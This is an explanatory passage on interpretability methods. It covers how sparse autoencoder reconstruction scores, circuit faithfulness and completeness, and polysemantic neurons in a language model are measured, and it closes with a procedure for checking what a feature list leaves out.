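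These figures look better than they are, partly because the baseline is the loss when the whole layer is set to zero. Zeroing a layer can do so much damage that any reconstruction looks good by comparison. Suppose the normal loss is 3.0 and zeroing the layer raises it to 4.0. A reconstruction that recovers 79% of that increase has a loss of 3.21. If the baseline were instead to set every neuron to its average activation, and that gave a loss of 3.5, the same reconstruction would recover only 58% of the increase.

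The larger problem is the long tail of rare or unimportant features. Suppose a layer has a million features, and the loss saved by the $n$th most important one is proportional to $1/n$. The top 49,000 or so, about 5% of the total, would recover 79% of the loss, but recovering 94.5% would take about 450,000. More than half of all the features would account for only the last 5.5%, and most of a neuron's secondary features could be among them.

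Bricken and colleagues give a similar warning, but they still think the 79% figure measures something real, because removing or amplifying individual features changed the model's predictions in ways that fitted the features' descriptions.

They also suggest a stricter measure, which replaces the activations with values that a language model predicts from the written descriptions. For 100,000 learned features, they estimated that this would cost $12,500 to $25,000 for a single passage of 4,096 tokens at 2023 prices. For one neuron, it would have cost 12 to 25 cents per passage, so it is a practical way to judge a description. If the French neuron's description mentions only French, the predicted activation on a formula is zero, and the rise in loss on formulas measures what the description leaves out. Errors in predicting the French activations will also raise the loss elsewhere.

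### Faithful and complete circuits

For a single behaviour, researchers can ask which units produce it, as Arora and colleagues did for subject-verb agreement. They used sentence openings such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" and not "has". The score $m$ is the logit of the correct verb minus the logit of the wrong one. To test a circuit $C$, they set every unit outside it to its average activation and calculated

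$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{m(C)-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness}=\frac{m(\overline{C})-m(\varnothing)}{m(M)-m(\varnothing)}.$$

Here $m(M)$ is the score of the full model, $m(\varnothing)$ is the score with every unit set to its average, and $m(\overline{C})$ is the score with only the circuit's units set to their averages. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0, so a low completeness value is good, despite the name.

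Suppose the full model scores 4 and the model with every unit set to its average scores 0. If the circuit alone scores 3.8 and the rest of the model alone scores 0.4, faithfulness is 0.95 and completeness is 0.10. Now suppose the model has two mechanisms for agreement, each enough to score 4 by itself. A circuit with only one of them has a faithfulness of 1, but its completeness is also 1 because the rest of the model still contains the other mechanism. Faithfulness alone would not show that the circuit is missing a mechanism.

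To choose units, Arora and colleagues compared the singular and plural versions of each sentence. They multiplied the change in each unit's activation by an estimate of how strongly the score depends on that activation. They computed this estimate in a version of the model with the nonlinear steps replaced by linear approximations for that sentence. They then kept the units with the highest values and tested them in the original model.

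By these two measures, the circuits of about 200 neurons were nearly perfect and as small as those built from published SAE features. An older scoring method had put neurons slightly behind SAE features. Llama has about 459,000 MLP neurons, so 200 is a tiny fraction. The number of distinct neurons may be even lower, because the study counts the same neuron at two positions in a sentence as two units.

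Each of these neurons could still respond to several features. The test sentences contain no French text or chemical formulas, so a neuron could respond to either without affecting the result. The circuit can also leave out a neuron that the model needs if the neuron has the same activation on every test sentence, because setting it to its average then changes nothing.

Several of the most important neurons do have mixed responses. The researchers looked at the strongest examples for some of them, in both directions:

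| Neuron | Positive activations | Negative activations |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 19, number 12056 | Apparently plural forms of "to be able to" in Spanish and Portuguese | Plural subjects in English |
| Layer 30, number 13476 | The end of a pair of names in English, such as "Chen and Sandino" | Plural verbs and nouns in other languages |
| Layer 17, number 4140 | Plural nouns in several languages | None given |

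The first two neurons can be described as "plural" only by ignoring the language and the sign.

A second experiment in the same study shows that neurons can be important without being easy to interpret. An automatic search found 257 neurons that had a large effect on the model's answer when it was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The researchers chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Strengthening or weakening a group changed the model's top answer for five of the six. Across 50 such questions, changing just one "say a capital" neuron made the model name the state instead of its capital in most cases. The other 234 neurons also affected the answer but had less helpful descriptions, so an explanation based only on the clear neurons would leave out most of the neurons involved.

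### Checking a list of features

Suppose an SAE has produced a list of features for the French neuron. The following procedure gives some idea of what the list leaves out:

1. **Choose a measure that fits the purpose.** Frequency is enough for describing what the neuron usually responds to. The rise in loss is better for explaining the model's predictions, and faithfulness and completeness suit a single behaviour. For rare but dangerous features, write down the ones that would matter and test each with its own text, because averages over ordinary text will hide them.
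2. **Compare the list with random baselines.** Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three partly random versions on the same data, repeating the runs where possible, and looking at each score separately. Some baselines need only arithmetic. The Arabic feature has 27 entries of at least 0.1 in absolute value, but a random direction of the same length would have about 12, so an entry of 0.1 in a layer that small is weak evidence of a secondary feature.
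3. **Plant known features.** Add a chosen direction to the recorded activations on randomly selected tokens, with a small effect on the French neuron, and then train a new SAE. Repeat this with frequencies from 1% down to 0.001%. If the SAE finds the planted feature at 0.1% but loses it at 0.01%, its failure to find a formula feature that occurs on 0.01% of tokens means very little. The true limit is probably worse, since planted features are independent of everything else in the text and should be easier to separate.
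4. **Inspect what the reconstruction leaves out.** For each token, subtract the reconstructed activation of the neuron from the real one, and read the text where the difference is largest or where using the reconstruction most increases the loss.

The last step is easy to skip because the final explanation often leaves out the remaining error. When Arora and colleagues built circuits from SAE features, they included the error as its own unit if its effect was large enough. Such a circuit can be faithful even though part of it is whatever the SAE failed to explain. The error can also contain much of a single neuron's response. If the French neuron has an average activation of 0.5 on formulas and the SAE reconstructs only 0.1, the SAE has missed most of the secondary response, even if it explains 95% of the variance in the layer.
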